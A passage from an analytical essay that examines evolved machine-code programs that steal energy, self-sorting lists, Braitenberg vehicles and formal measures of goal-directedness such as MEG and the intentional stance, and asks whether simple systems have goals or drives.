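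Among bacteria, the spread of a strategy can only be interpreted as reproduction, not imitation. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) grew ordinary *Escherichia coli*, which cooperate, together with a mutant that exploits them. They compared well-mixed flasks with tiny structured habitats and found that spatial structure stabilised the coexistence of the two strains. The game between the bacteria changed over time and eventually became a prisoner's dilemma. This supports the idea that spatial structure can protect cooperators outside a simulation, though bacteria are far more complex internally than a grid cell with one of two labels.

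Nowak and May's players would cooperate less if they tried to score well. A cooperator in the middle of a block scores 9, but would score 15.2 in that round by defecting. If players don't play against themselves and mutual defection has even a tiny payoff, defecting scores more whatever the neighbours do. If every player chose whatever would score most in the next round, the whole grid would defect at once.

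## Cooperation among evolving programs that compete for energy

Nowak and May chose the strategies in their model and the rule for how they spread, and their cooperators survived only beside other cooperators. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) instead let random machine code evolve its own way of copying itself, made every instruction use energy, and added an instruction that takes energy from another program. In their main experiments, stealing remained a minority behaviour, even among programs that met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters.

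### Code that runs on a budget

The population consists of 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, the microprocessor that Cicala and colleagues also used. Every program starts with 255 units of energy, the most it can hold. A round works like this:

1. Each program has a 1 in 128 chance of a random change to one byte, and receives 24 units of energy.
2. The computer pairs the programs, either at random from the whole population or with one of their four neighbours on a grid.
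3. It joins each pair into a ring of 64 bytes. Each program has its own processor, which starts at that program's first byte and can read or change any byte in the ring.
4. The processors run one instruction at a time, in random order. A program with energy E₁ runs the next instruction with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), and each instruction costs one unit.
5. After at most 512 steps, the computer cuts the ring in half and returns both halves to the population with whatever energy they have left.

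A program with 200 units therefore takes about four steps for every step a partner with 50 takes. Both programs run at once, so either can overwrite the other before it finishes.

The added instruction, STEAL, removes energy from the partner. The program that runs it receives 80% of that energy, and the rest disappears. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not run STEAL while copying itself, and a defector if it does.

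### The payoffs of one encounter

The shortest copying program that Jha and colleagues could write by hand has 11 bytes, and they take 11 units as the cost of copying. A program that receives 24 units and copies itself is then left with 13. Suppose that STEAL removes 16 units, of which the stealing program receives 12.8. If each program that steals does so once, the changes in energy are:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
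|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

The programs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 12.8 more units of energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but a pair gains 26 units in total if neither steals and only 19.6 if both do.

The table counts energy, but selection depends on the number of copies. When a program overwrites its partner, the partner's remaining energy stays with that half of the ring, so the new copy gets it. A program that steals 16 units and then overwrites its partner has therefore taken them from its own copy, and 3.2 of them are gone. Stealing helps a line of programs only if the extra energy lets the line win encounters it would otherwise have lost.

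### How rare stealing became

Jha and colleagues ran the main experiments for six million rounds. With random partners, stealing settled at low levels whether they fixed the amount that STEAL takes or let the programs set it. They attribute this to stealing programs wasting the energy they depend on, while the others save. A program that gains 13 units a round goes from 24 units to the maximum of 255 in 18 rounds. If it then meets a program with 24 units, it initially takes 91% of the steps and will probably overwrite its partner before its partner can overwrite it.

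They print one such encounter step by step. The stealing program consists of two STEAL instructions, a jump back to the start and some other code. It has 157 units of energy and its partner has 200. The first theft changes these totals to 168 and 184. The partner's first instruction then writes two new bytes over the STEAL that has just run. The second STEAL still works, and the totals become 179 and 165. But when the stealing program jumps back to its start, the new bytes send it to a halt instruction in its partner's code. The partner then copies its 32 bytes over the halted program, using one unit per byte. The copy starts with 177 units, including some that the stealing program took from the partner.

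Stealing could also be rare because mutations keep breaking the code for it. To test this, Jha and colleagues switched mutation off and added working replicators and STEAL instructions to a random soup, at 1% each. Stealing programs stayed below 20% of the population. They also stole much less when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

A formula in the paper seems to predict this drop. A stealing program should run out of energy before it finishes copying if

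2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ),

where ε is the income of each program, L the number of copying steps, α the share of stolen energy that arrives and δ the amount taken at each step. With 24, 11 and 0.8 for the first three, the limit is δ ≈ 16.8, which lies between 16 and 32. But the formula lets the partner's energy fall below zero. Eleven thefts of 16 units would take 176 units from a partner that has 24. In the simulation energy stops at zero, so the thefts could waste at most a fifth of those 24 units, and the stealing program would have plenty left for copying. The argument works better for two programs that steal from each other, because the same units can go back and forth and shrink by a fifth each time.

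A further experiment also counts against waste as the main explanation. Jha and colleagues varied the efficiency of stealing from 25% to 95% and the amount taken from 4 to 64 units, with ten runs for each combination. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte so that it would evolve more easily. If waste holds stealing back, efficient stealing should be more common. Instead, the share of stealing programs was 21%, 17%, 21% and 20% as efficiency rose. The amount taken made more difference, but in no clear order:

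| Units taken per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that steal | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

At 64 units the formula predicts starvation for three of the four efficiencies, yet 30% of programs stole. At 4 units it predicts starvation for none of them, and 11% of programs stole. Jha and colleagues accept that inefficiency alone doesn't explain the result. They suspect the cause is that programs can evolve how they copy themselves as well as whether they steal.

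### When the right to copy is settled

To test this idea, they built a much simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. The agents meet at random and keep their energy from one encounter to the next. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In every encounter, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and each agent's chance of passing on its strategy equals its share of the pair's energy.

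Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units each. If the winner is chosen after they interact, the cooperator has 8 units and the defector has 13.5, so the defector wins with probability 13.5/21.5, or 63%. Defectors take over the population under this rule.

If the winner is decided before a cooperator and a defector interact, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's strategy ends up in both places and so holds all 21.5 units. The defector's gain is therefore as likely to go to a cooperator as to a defector. The strategies differ in how they do among their own kind, where two cooperators gain 4 units between them and two defectors lose 1. Cooperators become richer, win more of their later encounters and take over. The result is the same if the copying also comes before the interaction, since each pair then interacts as two cooperators or two defectors.

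The payoffs are identical in all three cases. Earlier work, *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, reports that changing how many games a population plays between reproduction events can change which strategy wins. Nowak and colleagues showed that the order of birth and death also matters on a grid. But *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) reports that cooperators could have an advantage under any mixture of the two orders, and that only a pure birth-first rule prevented this. In large well-mixed populations, the order made almost no difference. Jha and colleagues' agents are well mixed, so their reversal must come from whether the latest payoff counts towards the right to copy.

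Jha and colleagues then let timing evolve. Each agent inherited one of the three timing rules along with its strategy, and the richer agent was more likely to impose its rule on the encounter. Cooperation took over when agents that both defected lost energy or stayed level. When they gained energy, cooperators still kept a substantial share. However, Jha and colleagues chose which rules to include, much as Moyano and Sánchez did, and two of the three favour cooperators.

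It is also unclear which rule best describes the machine-code programs. Their energy changes after every instruction, so a theft speeds up the stealing program at once. This resembles the order under which defectors win. The printed encounter shows how a partner can escape by writing early, but it is a single example. A better test would fix the order of stealing and copying in the soup itself, or measure when evolved programs start to write. Until someone does this, the model is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the main result.

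### Neighbours, unequal energy and a joint task

Cooperation in the spatial game needed neighbours, but here programs stole little with or without them, as long as all received the same income. Neighbours did make the programs more alike and, according to Jha and colleagues, more complex, as measured by how much better the soup compresses than its byte frequencies alone would allow. Identical copies also compress well, so the measured increase in complexity may partly reflect the programs' similarity.

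Whether programs interacted with neighbours or random partners mattered much more when income depended on a program's place on the grid. Programs with random partners stayed simple and had little energy. When partners were neighbours, good copying programs evolved in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones, and average energy ended up far higher. Jha and colleagues suggest that programs with random partners could not rely on a steady income.

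In the last set of experiments, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. Each program received a random number x and could add to it either a constant belonging to its place on the grid (the solo task) or its partner's number y (the joint task). Reading y took more instructions. If both programs solved the joint task, each earned 144 units, and if both solved the solo task, each earned 120. If one solved each task, the solo solver earned 168 and the joint solver 48. These payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma, in which solving the joint task counts as cooperation.

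When free energy was available only to programs below 25% of capacity, the joint task largely displaced the solo one. Stealing rose, then fell. Programs solved fewer tasks when free energy was easier to get, and more joint tasks when their partners were neighbours. Inherited energy may help explain why the joint task displaced the solo one. When a program overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, the copy inherits the energy the partner earned, so the program's lineage benefits from the pair's total. That total is 288 units for two joint solutions, 240 for two solo ones and 216 for one of each.

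### Not stealing as a form of cooperation

These programs reproduce by destroying whatever they are paired with, so "cooperative" is a generous word for them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this and say that cooperation here means avoiding wasteful theft, which leaves the partner energy for later use. But the partner benefits only if it survives. If the program overwrites it, the energy goes to the program's own copy, so leaving the energy is more like providing for offspring than helping a stranger.

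Not stealing is also an omission, so a program can count as cooperative just because the two bytes for STEAL never appeared in it. A cooperator in Nowak and May's game, by contrast, makes a move that gives its partner a point.

Solving the joint task is a better example, and so is SHARE, an instruction that Jha and colleagues added in a separate experiment to give energy to the partner without loss. Programs with more than 128 units received no income, so a program above that limit could give energy away, qualify for income again and perhaps get the energy back. With the amount fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population when the energy for an instruction came from the program running it, but sharing dominated when it came from the half of the ring containing the instruction. Making programs use their own energy to run instructions therefore does not generally suppress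 stealing. Jha and colleagues chose the income of 24 units after trying values from 12 to 64. They report that programs starved when income was too low and did not need one another when it was too high.

The main result also depends on open memory. The program in the printed encounter stopped a theft by rewriting its partner's code while it was running, which Ray's programs in Tierra could not have done. Jha and colleagues compare open memory to bacteria exchanging genes and AI agents sharing prompts, but they note that many systems keep their internal states private. Their experiments don't show what would happen if memory were only partly open.

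### What "self-interested" can mean for a program

Jha and colleagues attribute these results to "self-interested agents trying to maximize their energy", citing the experiment with SHARE. When the richer program of a pair always ran first, stealing and sharing were common and average energy rose. When the order was random, both were rare or brought no such gain. This is good evidence that energy affected which programs copied themselves, but it does not show that any program was trying to get energy, because selection would produce the same pattern among programs that were not trying to do anything.

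The phrase could mean that a program does whatever brings it the most energy in the current encounter. By that definition, most of these programs are not self-interested, because a self-interested program would steal, which yields 12.8 more units in either column of the table. Jha and colleagues also write that the programs solve the joint task "to maximize collective energy", which is yet another aim.

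It could instead mean that the program's behaviour tends to increase its copies. Biologists use the word this way for genes. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* describes research on genes in one organism whose "fitness interests" diverge, and *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes the related habit of speaking as if an evolving gene chose among options to survive and reproduce. A program that never steals can be self-interested in this sense, but so can anything that selection favours. The phrase therefore doesn't explain why these programs spread.

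Explanations in terms of goals can still be useful. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) argues that they can be shorter than step-by-step explanations and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they may leave things out. In the printed encounter, "the program defended itself" is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out that the two bytes that stopped the theft came from the program's first instruction, which does not depend on whether a theft is under way. It also leaves out that, after finishing its copy, the program began copying the copy back over itself, still using one unit of energy per byte. A program that represented its interest in energy, or in having a copy, could have stopped.

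Unlike the Lenia patterns, these programs run short of something they need. A low energy reserve slows a program, but that alone does not make it favour one outcome over another. A drive would have to change what the program does. Evolution could in principle have produced such a drive, because Jha and colleagues gave the processor instructions for reading a program's own energy and its partner's. A program that stole only when its reserves were low would have something quite close to hunger. However, the program that won the printed encounter never ran the instructions for reading energy.

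## How to tell whether a simple system has goals

No goal appears in the code of Jha and colleagues' programs, or in the rules behind a glider or a Lenia pattern. But some researchers judge whether a system has a goal by its behaviour rather than its code or rules. They say a system has a goal if assuming that it does lets us predict its behaviour, or if it reliably reaches the same outcome from many starting points. If they are right, some of the counterexamples may have goals.

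### Two sensors and two motors

In a book of thought experiments from the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a small cart with a light sensor on each side and a motor for each wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster it turns the wheel it is wired to. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor receives more light. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp, then slows down as the light fades. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings towards the lamp, speeding up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression.

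The cart contains no record of a lamp or a destination. It also has no internal state that could make it more afraid on one day than on another, since the same readings always produce the same wheel speeds. Luck and d'Inverno infer motivation from different responses to the same stimulus, which this cart never produces. Yet someone who knows only that the cart attacks lamps can predict roughly where it will go. Braitenberg thought that people who infer a mechanism from behaviour alone usually guess one more complicated than the real one.

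### Numbers that sort themselves

The biologist Michael Levin and two colleagues looked for goal-like behaviour in something even more familiar. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took three methods that computer science students learn for putting a list in order. Normally one program surveys the list and moves the numbers. Here each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, follows its own copy of a rule:

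- A bubble cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order.
- An insertion cell sees everything to its left. If those cells are already in order and its left neighbour is larger, it moves one place left.
- A selection cell holds a target position, at first the far left. If the cell there is larger, the two swap.

Lists sorted themselves under all three rules. Zhang and colleagues then froze up to three cells to model damaged tissue. Some frozen cells could not start a move but could be pushed by others, and some could not move at all. The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists sorted by a central program with the same damage. With three immovable cells, the selection rule left an average of 2.9 errors and the bubble rule left 5.4.

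They also looked for what they call delayed gratification, meaning a temporary move away from a goal that leads to a gain later. The idea comes from the psychologist William James, who contrasted magnets kept apart by an obstacle with Romeo, who finds a way round the wall to Juliet. Their measure uses "sortedness", the share of cells that are larger than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). When sortedness falls and then recovers, delayed gratification is

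(rise − fall) / fall.

For the bubble rule, the measure averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Because a random walker also moves backwards sometimes, Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on this increase, which they take to show that the list backtracks more when it meets obstacles.

A list of four numbers shows where the backtracking comes from. Each line below follows from the one above by a single bubble swap:

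```
order      sortedness   pairs in the wrong order
2 4 1 3       75%                 3
2 1 4 3       50%                 2
1 2 4 3       75%                 1
1 2 3 4      100%                 0
```

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so delayed gratification is 1, although there is no obstacle to get round. The apparent sacrifice disappears if progress is measured instead by the number of pairs in the wrong order, which falls at every step. Under the bubble and insertion rules, this number never rises for any list, with or without frozen cells, because swapping two neighbours changes only their order relative to each other.

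The increase with frozen cells still shows that damage changes the route a list takes. But the centrally controlled versions of bubble and insertion sort had the same trend. Selection sort had no clear trend, even though its cells are the only ones that store a target and so come closest to having an explicit goal.

### Clustering by rule

When each cell runs its own rule, different cells in one list can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned two rules at random and measured how often neighbouring cells had the same one. This share starts at about 0.5, rises, and then must return to about 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, they gave the cells two labels but the same rule. The peak was still above 0.5, as expected for the highest point of a fluctuating quantity.

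| Rules in the list | Peak clustering | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

No cell can detect another cell's rule. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin agrees that the code contains no goal-directed loop and never checks its progress. But he says the clustering made him feel they were "uncovering hidden motivations for the patterns in its behavior". Solms, a neuropsychologist, suggests that a cell might prefer neighbours like itself because they are more predictable, and Levin finds this reasonable.

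Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain the clustering more simply. A list of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, while a list of bubble or insertion cells needs about 2,450 to 2,480. Cells with the faster rule get near their places first and so end up together, much as runners of similar pace bunch up in a long race without trying to. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 10, ten times each, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixes that combined a fast rule with a slow one. When both rules were slow, it peaked 13% of the way through.

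Levin also says in the podcast that the cells cluster even more when numbers repeat. In the paper, the clusters lasted longer with repeats, but peak clustering hardly changed. In the order of the table, the peaks were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71 with repeats and 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 without.

Zhang and colleagues use "goal" to mean any state that a system tends to reach even when things get in its way. This definition is legitimate, and it gives a sorting list the goal of being sorted. It also allows much stranger goals. In one experiment, bubble cells sorted the list downwards while selection cells sorted it upwards, and the list settled at a sortedness of 42.5%. If it settles there reliably, 42.5% would be its goal, although no cell follows a rule for reaching that value. Zhang and colleagues come close to saying this about clustering, which they describe as aiming for a value such as 0.69.

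Public criticism of this work has been informal. *Ep 259* (Hall, 2026), a podcast episode with "Bait and Switch" in its title, is devoted to Levin's claims about sorting. After hearing it, the forum user vladiim argued in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that letting each number act on its own replaces the original algorithm with a model of many simple agents, and researchers have known since the Game of Life that such models produce unexpected patterns. This is a fair objection to presenting the clustering as a hidden property of classical algorithms, since a central program has no mixture of rules to cluster. It doesn't apply to the delayed gratification, which the classical versions also showed. The user also goes too far in saying that agents with different strategies will of course separate, because bubble and insertion cells barely did.

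The deeper disagreement is about whether to start from physics or from behavioural science. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin says he would invert the usual pyramid of sciences, putting behavioural science at the bottom and using "physics" as the name for systems that seem to have little agency. If you start there, it is natural to look for motivations in a list being sorted. Most critics would want a reason to describe the list in terms of motivations rather than by its six lines of code.

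### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer taking the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, while one taking the "physical stance" uses its make-up and the laws of physics. For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified when it helps the observer predict what the system will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". For the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it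 wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

They turn this into a calculation. An observer has two families of explanation, devices (rules from inputs to actions) and agents (goals that the system pursues more or less competently). M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices, and M_g is the same average over the agents. If both families are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

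P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse takes one step. In ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, it always steps towards the cheese.

- The agent explanation is that it wants the cheese and steps towards it with some probability q. All values of q from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first, so M_g is the average of q¹⁰, which is 1/11.
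- The device explanation has a separate rule for each side, such as "if the smell comes from the left, step left", and each rule has its own unknown reliability. The average of q⁵ is 1/6, so M_d is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, or 77%. If the mouse always steps left, wherever the cheese is, M_d stays the same, but M_g falls to 1/2,772 and the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to 1.3%.

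The agent explanation is more probable in the first case because it uses one unknown number and the device explanation uses two. But an observer could also consider the device "step towards the smell", which needs only one. If that were the only device considered, the two explanations would each have a probability of 50%. The result therefore depends on which devices the observer includes and how likely each one is at the start. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and call the probability subjective. They point out that if the devices include every possible computer program, some of them plan, so describing an agent as a device never requires more than a fixed amount of extra description.

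In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device follows a table that fixes its next move from the kind of square it is facing and its last move. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables but only four goals, one for each balloon. Some paths were classified as devices and others as agents, and an agent could switch from one balloon to another and still be classified as an agent if it rarely did so.

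We can infer little about a system's internal workings from a high probability that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues stress that an observer can have strong reason to take the intentional stance towards a purely reactive system. Braitenberg's cart with crossed wires would probably be classified as an agent if the observer's device models were crude enough. In the terms used here, they have made goal attribution precise, but whether the system has an explicit goal is a separate question.

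### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal explanation with pure chance instead of with a family of devices. They ask how much assuming that a system pursues a given goal improves predictions of its choices. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

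To predict anything from U, one needs a model of how a system that pursues it would behave. They use the most random behaviour compatible with a given level of success, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single choice, this means that the system takes action d with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d),

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

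MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of possible actions and E is the average over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse like the one above as their example. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that step a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. The two methods rank four mice in much the same way, if the probabilities come from ten trials as before:

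| Mouse | Probability of an agent | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 77% | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 8 times in 10 (4 of 5 on each side) | 65% | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 1.3% | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 77% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable from its effect on the cheese as one that always seeks it, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score.

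Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change MEG. It is zero for random behaviour and for any outcome the system cannot affect, and it is highest when there is a single best action and the system always takes it. MEG also tends to be higher when there are more decisions to predict, so a score of 3 for a chess program and 0.69 for a mouse would not show that the program wants to win more than the mouse wants cheese.

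Like the Bayesian comparison, MEG is calculated from behaviour. Both of Braitenberg's carts would score well for distance from the lamp, one by increasing it and the other by reducing it. A cart that carried a map with the lamp marked on it would also score well.

### Robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life

Besides prediction, another possible criterion is whether the system optimizes. In the essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint calls a system "optimizing" if it moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. The more disturbance it withstands, the more robust it is. It is retargetable if a small change would send it to a different target.

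*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines these two ideas exactly. A pattern is robust for a set of target states, within a set of surroundings, if the grid eventually reaches a target state whenever the pattern starts in any of those surroundings. One example is the eater, a small stationary pattern that can absorb a glider and recover its shape. If the surroundings contain only gliders approaching in a way the eater can absorb, the grid always ends up empty except for the eater. A glider does not return to its old path after something deflects it, so the post classes it with satellites rather than with optimizing systems.

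A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. A glider gun, which repeatedly fires gliders, can send them into any quarter of the grid if someone rotates it. A pattern that works as a computer can produce different outputs if someone changes its input.

How much these definitions show depends on what counts as a small change or a wide range of surroundings, which the post doesn't specify. Rotating a gun is a small change measured by the length of the instruction ("turn it 90 degrees") but a large one measured by the number of cells that differ. Giving the computer a new input is a small change by either measure. The range of surroundings raises a similar problem. A stray live cell on an empty part of the grid dies at once, so every finite pattern "recovers" from it. The post originally counted the empty grid as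 an optimizing system for this reason, but dropped the example because it would let in every finite pattern.

The sorting list does well by these standards. It reaches the same final order from any of the 100! possible starting orders, and replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the rule makes it sort the other way. Braitenberg's cart is also retargetable, since swapping two wires turns approach into avoidance. Neither contains an explicit goal, so retargetability alone does not show that a system has one. Retargetability is better evidence when the change affects a single part whose only function is to set the outcome. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains and leaves everything else the same, so it makes sense to call the setting a goal.

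The post also suggests that being easy to retarget may conflict with being robust. If a small change can retarget a pattern, something in its surroundings may make that change by accident. The computer in the Life grid is easy to retarget through its input, so it is not robust to anything that alters the input.

### Beliefs that belong to the observer

A regulator is a system that keeps something within bounds, such as a thermostat. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. If so, simple machines that regulate well would have more inside them than they seem to. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only some regulators, and that Braitenberg's vehicles and many later examples seem to manage without a model. They prove a different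 theorem, which holds for all regulators but changes what "having a model" means.

Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its action and changes with what it senses. The environment has a state y. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y), such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of pairs, all of them in G, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in state x, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

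ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The theorem is that the agent is a good regulator if and only if these attributed beliefs always change as a reasoner's would, given what the agent does and senses, and always imply that its goal is met.

For example, a thermostat might have two states, heating and idle. The room warms by one degree per step in the heating state and cools by one degree per step in the idle state. The thermostat switches to heating at 20°C or below and to idle at 24°C or above. R can contain "heating" paired with 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees and "idle" paired with 21, 22, 23 or 24. Each pair leads to another pair in R, so the room stays within bounds. An observer can say that the thermostat, while heating, believes the room is between 20°C and 23°C. When the sensor registers 24°C or more, the thermostat switches to idle, and its attributed belief changes to "between 21°C and 24°C".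 The new belief is consistent with the evidence but less precise than it could be, which is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget details.

Another observer could add "heating" at 19°C and "idle" at 25°C to R, and R would still meet all the conditions. The heating thermostat would then believe that the room is between 19°C and 23°C, although nothing in the thermostat has changed. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

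Some of these beliefs are also trivial. A doorstop has only one state and does its job by staying where it is. The theorem lets us interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes, even when the door moves. Virgo and colleagues place most interesting systems somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

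McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove more generally, in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, that every system that takes inputs and gives outputs can be described as acting optimally for some goal in some environment that it believes it is in. One reason is that if success is certain whatever the system does, everything it does is optimal. Being able to describe a system in terms of goals and beliefs therefore cannot distinguish agents from anything else. The fact that someone can describe a glider as having goals doesn't show that it has them, since the same argument would apply to the doorstop.

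Looking inside a system somewhat narrows the range of goals we can attribute to it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to assign a belief to each internal state. Those beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule when the system receives an input, and the system's actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and goal. Someone who knows the system's mechanism can check whether an interpretation meets these conditions. But the interpretation can assume an environment that differs from the real one, and different interpretations can fit the same system.

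### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can tell whether a simple system has goals. Their most persuasive argument is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. In an ordinary maze, it would take the same path whichever goal it had. Replacing the cheese with another yellow object would distinguish some of these goals, but there are always finer distinctions, and a researcher has to stop testing at some point.

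They also object that MEG fails in odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. MEG is zero in that case, which seems right for a goal that the mouse's choices cannot affect. A better objection is that MEG soon becomes too long to calculate when two mice compete for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects it to do. But MEG can still be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

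They argue that looking for goals inside a system is no easier, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. The result counts against only one crude way of looking inside, and giving each network a few examples to classify would probably have revealed its task. A network that sorts points into two groups is also a poor example of a system that might have goals.

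Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measurements describe the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. That seems right, as the thermostat with two sets of beliefs illustrates, but it doesn't follow that any answer is as good as another. Once the goal and the possible actions are fixed, everyone who calculates the MEG of the 80% mouse will get 0.19. Virgo and colleagues insist on the observer's role, but they also say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

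An observer can distinguish simple systems from one another by checking whether attributing a goal to a system improves predictions of its behaviour, interfering to see whether it still reaches the outcome, and looking inside it for a stored target.

| System | Does a goal help to predict it? | Does it recover from interference? | Is there a stored target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | No | No, if someone kicks it away | No |
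| Cart with crossed wires | Yes, "reach the lamp" | Yes, if someone moves the lamp | No |
| List of bubble cells | Yes, "be in order" | Yes, if someone shuffles it | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, "keep the room at 21°C" | Yes, if someone opens a window | Yes, the setting |

Interfering with a system or looking inside it can also correct a first impression. The *Portia* spiders that Okasha describes seemed to plan their detours until experiments showed that they were following horizontal lines. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from the brains of mice which suggest that the animals track their progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself. They offer this as a reason to doubt that goals can be found inside a system, but it is also an example of researchers looking inside a system to learn whether it represents a goal or its progress through a task. This is harder in large artificial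 networks, though Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in a language model.

The cart and the list of bubble cells have goals by the standards of prediction and recovery. They therefore show that autonomous behaviour does not need an explicit goal, but not that it can do without a goal in this looser sense. The case that it does not need motivation is stronger, because motivation has to vary. An experimenter can test for motivation by keeping the outside situation the same and seeing whether an internal change alters what the system favours, as hunger does in a rat. A cart with crossed wires always steers the same way when its sensors receive the same light.

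## Experiments that switch a drive on and off in learning agents

An experimenter can build two versions of an artificial agent, one with a drive and one without, and keep everything else the same. Gadanho's comparison did not do this, because her robot without drives also did no learning. Several later experiments come closer. Most of them are about helping, and their results appear to conflict. In some, agents help only when another agent's need counts as part of their own, while in others, agents trained only on their own payoffs learn to cooperate.

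### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

In 1997 the primatologist Frans de Waal reported that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated this situation with two agents, a possessor that has food and a partner that does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step, then stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which sets the partner's energy to high. The partner cannot act. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

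The possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the reduction in a drive D:

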